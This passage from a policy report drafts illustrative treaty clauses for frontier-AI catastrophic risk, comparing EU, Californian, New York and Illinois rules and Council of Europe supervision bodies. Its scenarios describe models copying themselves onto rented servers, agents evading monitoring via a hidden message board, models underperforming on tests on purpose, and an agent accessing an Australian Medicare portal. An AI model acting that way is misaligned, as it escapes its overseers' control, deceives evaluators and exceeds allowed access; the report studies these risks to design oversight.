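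Designation is harder under a treaty than in the EU, because each government would decide about its own companies and might prefer not to designate a national champion's models. The protocol could let any Party ask another to designate a model. The host government could still refuse, but it would have to answer within thirty days and give the other Parties its reasons.

Any number in the protocol will go out of date. The EU expected this, so the AI Act's threshold is an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with measures of capability, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can itself change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. Its review must consider, among other things, whether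 outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is difficult while companies keep their compute figures private.

A treaty would be slower than either, so its numbers belong in an annex that is easy to update. The sample clauses in this section, including the one below, are this report's own illustrations, not official proposals.

> *Illustrative clause: covered models*
>
> 1. Each Party shall treat a general-purpose AI model as a covered model if:
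>
> (a) the developer has used, or plans to use, more computing power to train it than the amount in Annex I;
>
> (b) the model has a capability listed in Annex II, or the developer has reason to expect that it will; or
>
> (c) the Party's competent authority designates it because it presents a comparable risk.
>
> 2. The Parties shall review both annexes every year.

The words "has reason to expect" matter for a company like DeepSeek, which could train below the compute threshold and still know from its earlier models that the next one will be very good at hacking.

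### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly, so the figure of 50 is a political choice. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York and Illinois have almost the same definition as California.

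The conditions attached to the numbers are more of a problem than the numbers themselves. Under SB 53, the numbers apply only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user.

The earlier attack on the electricity grids might therefore fall outside California's definition of a catastrophe, because the model gave no help with a listed weapon, it had not evaded its user, and the criminals were supervising it. If they had let the model continue unsupervised, the definition would probably have covered the attack.

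The model that escaped onto rented servers is an easier case under SB 53, because it evaded its developer's control and could foreseeably go on to kill people. It was the harder case under the Convention's human-rights duties. A drafter who copied SB 53 would therefore close the gap for the escaped model but create one for cases that the human-rights duties cover more easily.

The Code of Practice has better wording for both. It lists cyber offence as a separate risk, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and does not require the model to act alone. It defines loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no minimum number of deaths. The protocol could adopt both definitions and the Code's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could leave out the Code's fourth category, harmful manipulation, since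 governments would argue at length about what counts as manipulation and the Convention already has an article on protecting democratic processes.

SB 53's numbers would still be useful for deciding how serious other harms must be, but the protocol should count a connected series of events as well as a single incident. If ten hospitals lost power in the same week and fifty people died as a result, the harm would be as catastrophic as if they had all died in one building.

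### Assessing risk before training and internal use

Existing rules on frontier AI cover models before release better than Article 16 of the Convention does, but none of them guarantees a full assessment before a company's own staff start using a model.

Companies that sign the Code promise to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. They must complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market. A company could therefore train a model and give it to thousands of its own employees after running only the lighter evaluations, unless those results prompted it to do more.

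SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it can propose a different reasonable schedule. The word "extensively" also lets the developer decide when internal use is serious enough to need a review.

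A treaty could replace these choices with two fixed deadlines. The developer would submit an assessment before it started training a covered model, and another before its staff used the model for anything other than testing. This would work only if the research exclusion did not apply to these assessments.

A developer can assess a model's risks before training it, although nobody can measure the model's capabilities yet. The developer knows how much compute it will use, how its last model performed, which computers it will use, and whether they have internet access. It can forecast what the model will be able to do and say who has the authority to stop the run. The Code already requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their existing models has reached. A regulator could compare the forecast with what happened, and a company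 whose models regularly turned out more dangerous than it predicted would have to explain why the regulator should trust its next forecast.

### Safeguards tied to capability levels

A developer can measure whether a model has reached a capability level without having to estimate the chance of an accident. The Code requires each developer to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for the main risks, with at least one tier above what the current model can do. The developer describes the protections it would need at each tier and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

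SB 53's version is looser: a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the measures it takes in response. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that version did not prescribe any particular standards for these plans.

In both systems, the company writes the levels itself. A careless company can set its first level so high that no model will reach it for years, and a careful competitor then loses time on safeguards that the careless company does not yet have to adopt. A treaty could set a few minimum levels for everyone. For example, Annex II could list a model's ability to copy itself onto another computer and keep running there without human help. Once a model could do this in a test, its developer would have to keep it off the open internet, run it in an isolated environment, and have a person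 approve any connection to an outside system.

A fixed level would have settled the earlier disagreement between two assessors over the probability of a disaster. They would only have needed to know whether the model could copy itself. If it could, it would not have gotten unsupervised internet access.

The duty to keep a self-copying model off the internet is much easier to judge than the duties in the existing texts, although lawyers will object that it is too vague. Their objection is fair when applied to the existing texts. The Code repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures and defines the word by reference to best practices and the state of the art. Two honest regulators could easily disagree about whether a company had met that standard, and a government that wanted to protect a company could always find a reading that suited it. The protocol needs some general language for dangers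 that nobody has thought of, but its most important duties should be ones where an outsider can answer yes or no from the facts.

Fixed levels work only if tests reliably show whether a model has reached them. A developer might not try very hard to make its model show what it can do, and some models may deliberately do badly when they detect an evaluation. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities, and to work at least as hard to draw them out as a criminal trying to misuse the model would. The protocol should include the same requirements, since otherwise a model could stay below a level by deliberately failing the test.

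The same annex could set minimum security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy. The Code's baseline includes defending against a group of roughly ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, which is unusual in security rules but appropriate for the risk of losing control of a model.

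### Independent evaluation

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year from 1 January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. California's SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they were involved.

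A compliance audit can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a company's published plan says it will test each model's hacking ability on a particular set of fifty problems, and the auditor confirms that the company ran all fifty. If the problems were too easy to reveal what the model could do, the company passes the audit even if the model is dangerous.

The Code is closer to what a protocol needs because it requires outside evaluators to test the model. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. They should get enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they should also get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This access matters because criminals may find ways to remove the safeguards, and an escaped model may no longer have them.

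Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, it need only account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may use this exception often. It also lets them benefit from a shortage that makes their models riskier. The protocol should make the developer wait for a qualified evaluator, at least for models that have reached a level in Annex II.

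A treaty could ease the shortage by having Parties recognise one another's evaluators. If a government institute in London had tested a model properly, the authorities in Tokyo and Oslo could accept the result and test only what the institute had not covered, which would also save companies time. The protocol should also let the national authority choose the evaluator and charge the developer for the work, since an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

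### Reporting incidents

The Code's deadlines depend on what went wrong, and they start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then provide updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

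SB 53 gives a developer fifteen days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governor Kathy Hochul said when she signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 that it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Deadlines matter less than what a developer has to report. Under SB 53, a developer must report theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model only if this causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model that copied itself onto rented servers and hurt nobody would therefore not count as a reportable loss of control,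 and its developer would have to report it only if it had escaped by deception. The Code is broader because it names a model's theft of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) criticises the Code's criteria for reporting serious incidents as unclear.

#### The Medicare incident

A reported incident in Australia shows how these rules work in practice. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

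The exact date in August when OpenAI found out is missing, but most of the delay came before then, whichever day it was. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and the government waited another 40. If it found out on 31 August, those figures are 74 and 10.

Whether the Code would have required a report depends on what the agent did. If it broke into the portal, this could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. The report would then have been due between 6 August and 5 September, so 10 September would have been late on any assumption. If the agent only reached public pages, there may have been nothing to report. The Code would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia in either case, because its reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities responsible for the AI Act.

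SB 53 would probably not have applied, because accessing a health portal does not fit any of California's categories unless somebody suffered physical harm or the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it had applied, the deadline would have been between 16 August and 15 September, and a company that found out on or after 26 August could lawfully have waited until 10 September. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

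A treaty could fill this gap by obliging governments to warn one another. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, concluded in 1986 within months of the Chernobyl disaster, requires a country to notify "forthwith" the states that an accident may physically affect. The AI Convention only requires its Parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" and sets no deadline.

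The next clause is also this reference's own illustration.

> *Illustrative clause on incidents*
>
> 1. Each Party shall require developers to review, at least every seven days, the records of covered models' access to outside computer systems.
>
> 2. Each Party shall require a developer to notify the competent authority within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that a covered model has, without authorisation, entered an outside computer system, copied itself or evaded monitoring, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
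>
> 3. Within 24 hours of receiving this notice, the authority shall notify every State whose people or systems the incident may affect, including States that are not Parties.

| Rule | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if the access was a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | The EU's AI Office and any relevant national authority |
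| SB 53, if the access counted as a critical safety incident | 16 August | 15 September | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Illustrative clause, if the access was unauthorised | 4 August | 3 September | The national authority, which tells Australia within a day |

The weekly review would make more difference than the shorter deadline. If the United States had been bound by this clause and OpenAI's review had caught the access, OpenAI would have known by 25 June, the American authority by 28 June and Australia by 29 June, 73 days before the Australian government heard. The review might have missed the access, because one visit to a portal can be hard to spot among millions of log entries. Australia took part in negotiating the Convention but does not appear in the Dutch government's treaty database as a signatory, so the clause would have helped Australia only because it refers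 to states that are not Parties.

Companies will complain that the clause covers too much. AI agents visit many websites, and a regulator who receives ten thousand reports of trivial trespasses may overlook the one that matters. SB 53's narrow list avoids this problem but excludes nearly every warning that comes before a disaster. A better solution is to let companies group minor incidents. The Code already allows a single report for several similar incidents within the same period, and the Parties could let developers send a weekly list of minor ones.

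The clause would also cover the unauthorised message board from the Hugging Face example, as long as the agents had used it to evade monitoring, even if OpenAI had shut the evaluation down before any agent left its environment. Under the Code, this would have been a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses in the Code serve mainly to prompt companies to update their own assessments, and there is no separate deadline for reporting them.

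To make companies more willing to report, the protocol could borrow two protections. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but requires officials to publish an anonymised summary each year.

### A power to halt

The existing rules are weakest when a company decides to continue and a government thinks it should stop. The Code tells a developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but the developer makes that judgement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under the AI Act to restrict a model on the market or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That may not help with a model that the company has never put on the market. Illinois relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,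 according to Latham & Watkins. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model may regard $3 million as a minor expense.

Treaties have required similar powers over other dangerous technology. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, to which the United States is a party, requires each state to have a licensing system for nuclear power plants and the power to suspend or revoke licences. It leaves these decisions to national regulators, so no international body can shut down an American reactor. The protocol could work the same way.

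> *Illustrative clause on suspension*
>
> 1. Each Party shall ensure that its competent authority can order a developer to suspend the training, internal use or release of a covered model for up to 30 days if:
>
> (a) the developer has not completed an assessment or evaluation that this Protocol requires;
>
> (b) the model has a capability listed in Annex II and the developer does not have the corresponding safeguards in place; or
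>
> (c) the model has acted outside the developer's control and the developer cannot show that it has regained control.
>
> 2. The authority may renew the order while the reason for it remains. The developer may challenge the order promptly before a court.

This clause, like the others, is this reference's own illustration. It requires governments to have the power but not to use it in every case, which makes the clause easier to accept and also easier to ignore. A stricter version would make suspension automatic under (c). That seems justified, because a company that cannot say where its model is running has little basis for claiming it can safely continue.

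A government could do a great deal of damage by using a halt to punish a company for political reasons or to help a domestic rival, so the grounds for a halt are specific and a court can review them. The authority could also halt a harmless model by mistake, but that is much easier to repair than failing to halt a dangerous one. A company whose harmless model is stopped for 30 days loses a month and perhaps a lot of money, but it still has the model. If the authority fails to stop a dangerous model, copies may end up on computers that nobody can find.

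An order to the developer would not stop copies of the model that had already escaped. The authority would also need the power to order companies that rent out servers to look for these copies and shut them down, and it would need help from other countries if the servers were abroad.

### How duties on states reach companies

A treaty binds the governments that ratify it, and OpenAI cannot ratify anything. Each of the duties above would therefore begin with an obligation on a state to require something of developers by law. Parliament would pass the law, a national authority would apply it, and the company would face penalties if it broke it. (Who checks that governments actually do this is a separate problem.)

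The word "require" matters because the Convention leaves governments room to rely on voluntary promises from companies, which a protocol should rule out for covered models. The protocol could follow the Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its parties to ensure that companies can be held liable and face "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions. The same words in an AI protocol would make it hard for a government to defend a fine too small to deter the company.

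The protocol must also settle which government is responsible. A company might have its headquarters in San Francisco, train its model in Norway and sell it in Tokyo. If only the headquarters country had duties, a developer could avoid the protocol by moving to a country that hadn't joined, and American developers would not be covered unless the United States joined. Each Party should therefore regulate developers based in its territory, training done there and models offered there. Several governments might then regulate the same model, so if the headquarters country is a Party, the protocol should give it most of the regulatory work and let the others rely on its results.

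### Fitting the protocol into EU law

The EU plans to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). This was convenient for the Convention itself because the Act and the Convention have similar definitions and overlapping duties. The Commission also argued that the Act's exemptions for research, national security and military activities matched the Convention's scope.

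A protocol on catastrophic risk would match the Act less closely. The Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU could use these rules to implement much of the protocol. But a 72-hour reporting deadline, or a duty to submit an assessment before training, would go beyond the binding text. The Code is more detailed, but it is voluntary, so the EU could not rely on it to meet a binding treaty duty. The Act allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, which would solve part of this problem. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to cover models that companies use only internally.

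The overlap also affects who would ratify. The Commission reasoned that the EU alone could conclude the Convention, because EU law already covered most of the subject and a separate agreement by the member states might interfere with it. The same reasoning would apply to a protocol that stayed close to the Act, so the EU could ratify it without waiting for 27 national parliaments, which would save years. But a protocol closer to the Act would also add less for Europe. A drafter could reduce this tension by using the Act's terms wherever they work and limiting the new duties to assessment before training and internal use, quick notice of incidents, and suspension.

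### Duplicating existing law

American companies already complain about having to follow different rules in different states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". Either way, a treaty that added a fourth set of forms would take up time that companies could spend on testing.

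SB 53 sensibly lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with California's. The protocol could likewise let a Party accept a report that a company has already filed under another Party's equivalent law. A developer could then write one incident report and send it to several authorities. This would work only if the Parties required the same information, so they should agree on a common form. The Code's list of contents would be a good start.

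If the United States ratified, a federal law could implement the protocol and California could accept its reporting rules. Without a federal law, the federal government would have to show that state laws met its obligations under the protocol, which they would not. None of the three states could promise to warn Australia on behalf of the United States, and their laws might not cover companies based in the other 47.

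Duplicating existing rules is also useful because a treaty makes them harder to weaken without other governments noticing. A state legislature can repeal its AI law next year, and the Commission can rewrite its Code after a change of leadership. For a company that already follows the strictest existing rules, the protocol would mainly require its competitors to follow them too.

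## Supervising the protocol through the Conference of the Parties

A government that ratified the protocol would promise to make its companies assess dangerous models, and to stop them if necessary. The other Parties would want to know whether it was keeping that promise, particularly if their own companies were losing time by complying. The Convention already has a supervision system, and the protocol could rely on it, extend it or create a new one.

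### What the Convention provides

The Conference of the Parties consists of government representatives. Under Article 23 of the Convention, they consult periodically on how to apply the Convention, whether to supplement it, and new legal, policy and technological developments. They can make non-binding recommendations about how to interpret the text. They can also hold public hearings, where an engineer or an outside researcher could contradict a government's account of what a developer had done.

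Under Article 23, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe calls meetings of the Conference as needed rather than on a fixed schedule, and must call one if the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties ask for it. The Council of Europe's explanatory report is stricter, allowing a meeting only on such a request. The treaty's words should prevail, but a cautious Secretary General might still wait for a request.

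Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the Convention to public authorities and private actors. The Conference decides the format of the reports. A Party does not have to report on activities that Article 3 excludes, so a government could file a complete and honest report without mentioning a model that its intelligence agency was training.

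Article 25 is the closest the Convention comes to a duty to warn. Parties exchange information "as appropriate" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The article also encourages parties to include states outside the Convention in these exchanges, which would matter if a model escaped to a server in one of those states.

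Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial domestic oversight body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Party can designate an existing body, such as its data-protection authority. The drafters also accept oversight functions inside a government department if they are separate enough from the politicians. For frontier AI this is probably the most valuable article of the five, because a competent national regulator would catch far more problems than a committee that meets occasionally in Strasbourg. But the Convention does not provide for anyone outside the country to check that the regulator is competent.

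Article 29 requires Parties to try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can take a dispute to the Conference if both agree, but the Conference only advises. If Norway thought Japan had left a dangerous developer unregulated, Japan would have to discuss it, but Norway could not take the matter to a court or arbitrator without Japan's consent.

### What is missing for catastrophic risk

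The Convention's reporting system might be adequate for biased hiring tools, where a government can learn from its mistakes and describe the improvements in its next report. It gives no one the right to inspect, so the other Parties know only what a government chooses to tell them. The Conference's secretariat has no permanent technical staff who could test a model. The Conference has no emergency procedure and cannot order a Party to do anything.

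The Convention also provides almost no sanctions. Under Article 23(8), the Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles. It may take similar measures against a non-member if the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations with that state on similar grounds. Neither rule penalises a Party simply for breaking the Convention.

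The Conference may also be a poor judge of whether a Party has complied, because its members are the governments under examination. The EU's share of the votes could make this worse, since the Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27, one for each member state. If the Parties were the EU, Norway, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Japan, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. Under simple majority voting, it could adopt a recommendation criticising a British developer, or block one criticising a French developer, even if every other Party disagreed.

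The Parties could fix some of this without a protocol. They have to agree on rules of procedure in the Convention's first year, and those rules could provide for an online meeting within two days of an emergency and a list of emergency contacts. But the rules need consensus, so one Party could block them if it kept objecting. The power to enter a company's offices or issue binding orders would need a treaty.

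### Inspectors with a right of entry

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has the strongest powers of the Council of Europe bodies that a drafter might copy. A 1987 treaty created it to visit prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where public authorities hold people. All 46 members of the Council of Europe have joined the treaty, and each state party can have one seat on the committee. The committee had 42 members at the end of 2025, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026).

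The CPT's inspectors can travel anywhere in a country, enter any place of detention, obtain the information they need and interview prisoners in private. They can also enter military detention facilities, even though national defence is outside the Council of Europe's competence. The Council of Europe reported that the committee made 22 country visits in 2025, its most in any year, and inspected 182 places of detention. Fourteen of the visits were ad hoc, made because the committee thought the circumstances required them.

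The CPT cannot punish anyone. Its reports are confidential unless the government agrees to publication. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve the situation, two thirds of the members can vote to issue a public statement. The CPT's *Public statements* page lists eleven between 1992 and 2024, four of them about Russia.

The most recent statement on that list, issued in July 2024, concerned Azerbaijan. Civic Solidarity's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan* attributes it to the authorities' "outright refusal" to cooperate. The committee also published the whole report of its 2022 visit. Hajizada (2024), in *Commentary by Aykhan Hajizada, Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, objected that the treaty required Azerbaijan's consent to publish it. The CPT still returned in September 2025 and visited police stations, prisons and a detention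 centre of the security service. The committee had kept its access despite the statement, although this does not show that prisoners were any better off.

Russia's record is discouraging. It received 30 visits between 1998 and 2021 but allowed publication of only 4 of the 27 resulting reports. In October 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Inspection and publicity seem to work best on governments that already care somewhat about their reputation, and the drafters of a protocol on AI should not expect these methods to achieve more.

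#### The CPT's powers at an AI developer

An AI inspectorate would need a right to run its own tests, preferably on a version of the model with few safeguards, because the evidence is in logs, test results and the model itself. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from walking through a data centre, whereas prison inspectors can learn a lot by walking into a cell. In 2025, for example, the CPT found four people living in cells of six square metres, two of them on mattresses half under the bunk bed.

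The power to interview people in private would be more useful to inspectors than the power to walk around the company's premises. An engineer might tell an inspector about an escape that the company had decided not to report. The protocol would have to override confidentiality agreements for these interviews and forbid the company from punishing her.

Companies will object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, and they have a point. A stolen copy of a frontier model would also be a safety problem in its own right. The inspectors therefore should not take the model's weights away. They could run their tests on the developer's own machines, leave with the results, and face criminal penalties for disclosing anything else. (The CPT's members must also keep what they learn confidential, even after they have left the committee.)

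Security clearance is harder, because a government that would let a foreign doctor into its prisons may not let a foreign computer scientist examine a model that its intelligence agency also uses. Under the anti-torture treaty, a government can refuse a particular outside expert in exceptional cases. It can also object to the time or place of a visit on grounds such as national defence, but must then immediately discuss alternatives with the CPT. An AI protocol could adopt both rules and let the host government choose from a list of cleared inspectors, as long as at least one was not its own national.

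The CPT also deals mostly with places that governments run, while most frontier developers are private companies. Each Party would have to pass a law letting inspectors in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer refuses them entry. An American law could provide for such warrants, but a company determined to evade inspection would probably take advantage of the delay.

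### Experts who evaluate governments

The Group of Experts on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings (GRETA) examines governments' policies more than individual premises. The parties to the Council of Europe's 2005 trafficking convention elect its members, who are up to fifteen independent experts. The convention has 48 parties, including Israel and Belarus.

GRETA works in rounds, the fourth of which began in 2023. In each round, it sends every government a questionnaire, normally visits the country to meet officials and charities, and publishes a report with the government's comments. A separate committee of the parties can then recommend changes and set a date for the government to report back. GRETA's findings can also inform binding court rulings. The European Court of Human Rights drew on GRETA's work in *S.M. v. Croatia* (2020), where it found that Croatia had not properly investigated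 an allegation of forced prostitution.

An expert body for frontier AI modelled on GRETA would mostly evaluate the national regulator. It could usefully ask whether the regulator had ever suspended a training run, how many of its staff could test a model, and whether it had followed up the last ten incident reports or only filed them. The body could answer these questions without access to a model's weights, which would avoid most of the difficulties over trade secrets and security clearance. Its experts could request a meeting with a developer but not require one, and they could not test whether a model was able to copy itself.

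GRETA's rounds are also too slow for AI. Each takes roughly four years, so if a similar body had evaluated a country just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its next visit would be due about now. GRETA also has an urgent procedure, which it used in September 2016 to visit Italy over fears that the authorities were sending trafficked Nigerian women home. The report came out four months later, in January 2017. That is quick for an expert report, but too slow to help while a model is spreading between computers. A body for AI would need a cycle of perhaps two years, and someone else would have to handle emergencies.

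### Contact points that answer at any hour

The Convention on Cybercrime has lighter supervision and much better arrangements for emergencies. Its committee consists of government representatives, like the AI Convention's Conference, and normally meets twice a year. The committee assesses how the parties apply particular articles, and it issues guidance notes on how the treaty covers new techniques, such as a 2022 note on ransomware. About 80 states have joined the treaty, including the United States and Japan.

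Each party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must name a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. If police in Paris trace a hacker to a server in Ohio, they can ask the American contact point to have the data on it preserved before the hacker deletes it. The data must then be preserved for at least 60 days. Obtaining the data usually takes much longer than having it preserved. In 2014 the convention's committee found that governments typically took six months to two years to answer formal requests for evidence.

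Neither the committee nor the network could examine a developer. They have no inspectors and no right to see a model, so questions of trade secrets and clearance hardly arise. The network could still help after an escape, because an unexplained intrusion looks like a crime until someone finds out that an AI agent did it. But once the police know that no human intended the break-in, they may doubt whether there is an offence to investigate. The contact points are also usually police or prosecutors, who know how to preserve evidence but cannot be expected to know what an escaped model may do next.

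A more basic mismatch is that preserving data does not stop a program. If the Ohio server were running a copy of an escaped model, the authorities would want its logs preserved, but they would also want it disconnected within minutes. A protocol should therefore give its contact points a direct line to an authority that can order both.

### A model escapes on a Friday evening

Suppose the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine, Japan and the EU are the Convention's only Parties. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in February, engineers at a London company discover that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers. They trace one copy to Oslo and another to Tokyo, where it is 3 a.m. on Saturday. From the logs, there appear to be more copies, but nobody can find them.

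If only the Convention applies, and British law adds no duty to report, the company does not have to call anyone. The engineers spend the weekend looking for the other copies, and on Monday morning the company decides to inform the British government. Officials want to be sure of the facts before they alarm anyone, and they can defend the delay because Article 25 lets them share information "as appropriate". On Wednesday evening they contact the Norwegian and Japanese governments through the embassies. Each government can then ask the local server company to disconnect its copy, or order it to if national law allows. By then five days have passed, and if each copy had made one more every day, the two that the engineers traced on Friday would have become 64.

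Norway also wants the Conference to meet. It needs two other Parties to join the request unless the Secretary General convenes the Conference himself. The Council of the European Union insists on helping to formulate every EU position, so the EU's representative has to coordinate each one with the member states. A meeting within three weeks would be fast. The Conference could then recommend better containment, and the British government could describe the incident in its next periodic report.

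Now suppose the same five Parties have a protocol with round-the-clock contact points, an expert body with a few technical staff on call, and the duties illustrated earlier. Under those duties, the company could wait until Monday evening to give notice, and the British authority until Tuesday evening. That is too long while copies are running, so assume the protocol also requires an immediate telephone call in such cases. The company calls the British contact point at 7 p.m., and by 8 p.m. the contact points in Oslo and Tokyo also know.

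Both authorities order the server companies to save the logs and disconnect the machines. During the night, the expert body's staff ask the developer how to recognise a copy, for example by the size of its files or the kind of traffic it generates. They send a description to every contact point, and to the governments of countries outside the protocol where servers are cheap to rent. On Saturday the British authority suspends the developer's own use of the model until the developer can show that it has regained control.

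| | Conference as it stands | Protocol with contact points and an expert body |
|---|---|---|
| When the British government hears | Monday morning, if the company decides to tell it | Friday, 7 p.m. |
| When Norway and Japan hear | Wednesday evening, if Britain thinks it appropriate | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| Who can disconnect the known copies | Norway and Japan, if their own laws allow | Norway and Japan, which must have this power |
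| Who helps to find the others | Whoever volunteers | The expert body's technical staff |
| Who can stop the developer | Britain, if its own law allows | Britain, which must have this power |
| When the Parties can discuss it together | After about three weeks | Saturday, by telephone |

The times are assumptions, and those in the protocol's column are optimistic because they depend on the company making the first call. A company that feared a suspension might still spend the weekend looking for the copies itself. The protocol also would not guarantee that anyone found the missing copies, and a government outside it could ignore the description. In both versions only national authorities can disconnect a server or stop a developer, and the protocol mainly gives them several more days to act. Leaving those powers with them seems right, since an official in Strasbourg has no police and would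 know less about the server in Oslo than the people in Oslo do.

### Money and expertise

Under Article 23(6), the Conference may propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to bring in outside experts. If the Parties wanted to hire five engineers, the ministers would have to agree, and Japan, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, would have no vote. A protocol should therefore create the technical posts itself.

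Article 23(7) requires Parties from outside the Council of Europe to help pay for the Conference, in amounts that each agrees with the Committee of Ministers. Council of Europe members pay through its ordinary budget. The drafters expected that some non-members would pay only within a budget approved by their legislature, so an American contribution could lapse in a year when Congress did not approve the money. The expert body should therefore not depend on that money to keep its emergency line open.

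The CPT is a rough guide to the staff and money needed. Its secretariat had 28 people at the end of 2025, some of them temporary, and it could make four of its 22 visits that year only with leftover pandemic funds and a donation from Germany. An AI body could be smaller, but its staff would be expensive because they could also work for AI developers. Borrowing them from national testing institutes would be cheaper.

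Companies can also provide expertise. The Council of Europe (2026) has signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI. Microsoft could reasonably train the body's staff, but it should not help judge OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake, or OpenAI's competitors.

### How strict the supervision should be

The argument for light supervision is that more states will join. Governments made the same argument when they chose a framework convention. As Stoyanova recounts, the 2020 feasibility study for the treaty gave three reasons for a looser text: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept it, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. A government that worries about industrial espionage will be more willing to write a report every few years than to admit foreign inspectors to its best laboratory, and after joining it might come to accept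 stricter supervision.

Membership figures are weak evidence for this. The Cybercrime Convention, which has a committee of governments, has about 80 parties around the world, while only European states have joined the anti-torture treaty. But the Committee of Ministers, which has been able to invite states from outside the Council of Europe to join the anti-torture treaty since 2002, has never done so, according to the CPT. Nobody knows how many would have accepted. The United States agreed to regular evaluation when it joined GRECO, the anti-corruption group, which suggests that it might accept expert visits, at least on a subject where they threaten no trade secrets.

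The argument against light supervision is that nobody verifies the Parties' reports. A Party could correctly report its AI law, its regulator and its maximum fine while its main developer has been running an untested model for six months and the regulator has two employees. The report would look the same if everything were in order. The CPT faces the same problem and complains that some governments answer findings of ill-treatment by reciting the laws that prohibit it, as though those laws proved it could not have happened.

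Weak supervision may also put off the most careful governments. A minister who is about to delay her country's leading company by three months will want some assurance that its foreign competitors face the same delay. Without it, she may decide that the protocol only penalises honest countries, and keep her country out. Supervision may therefore deter some states, but others would join only if there were enough of it.

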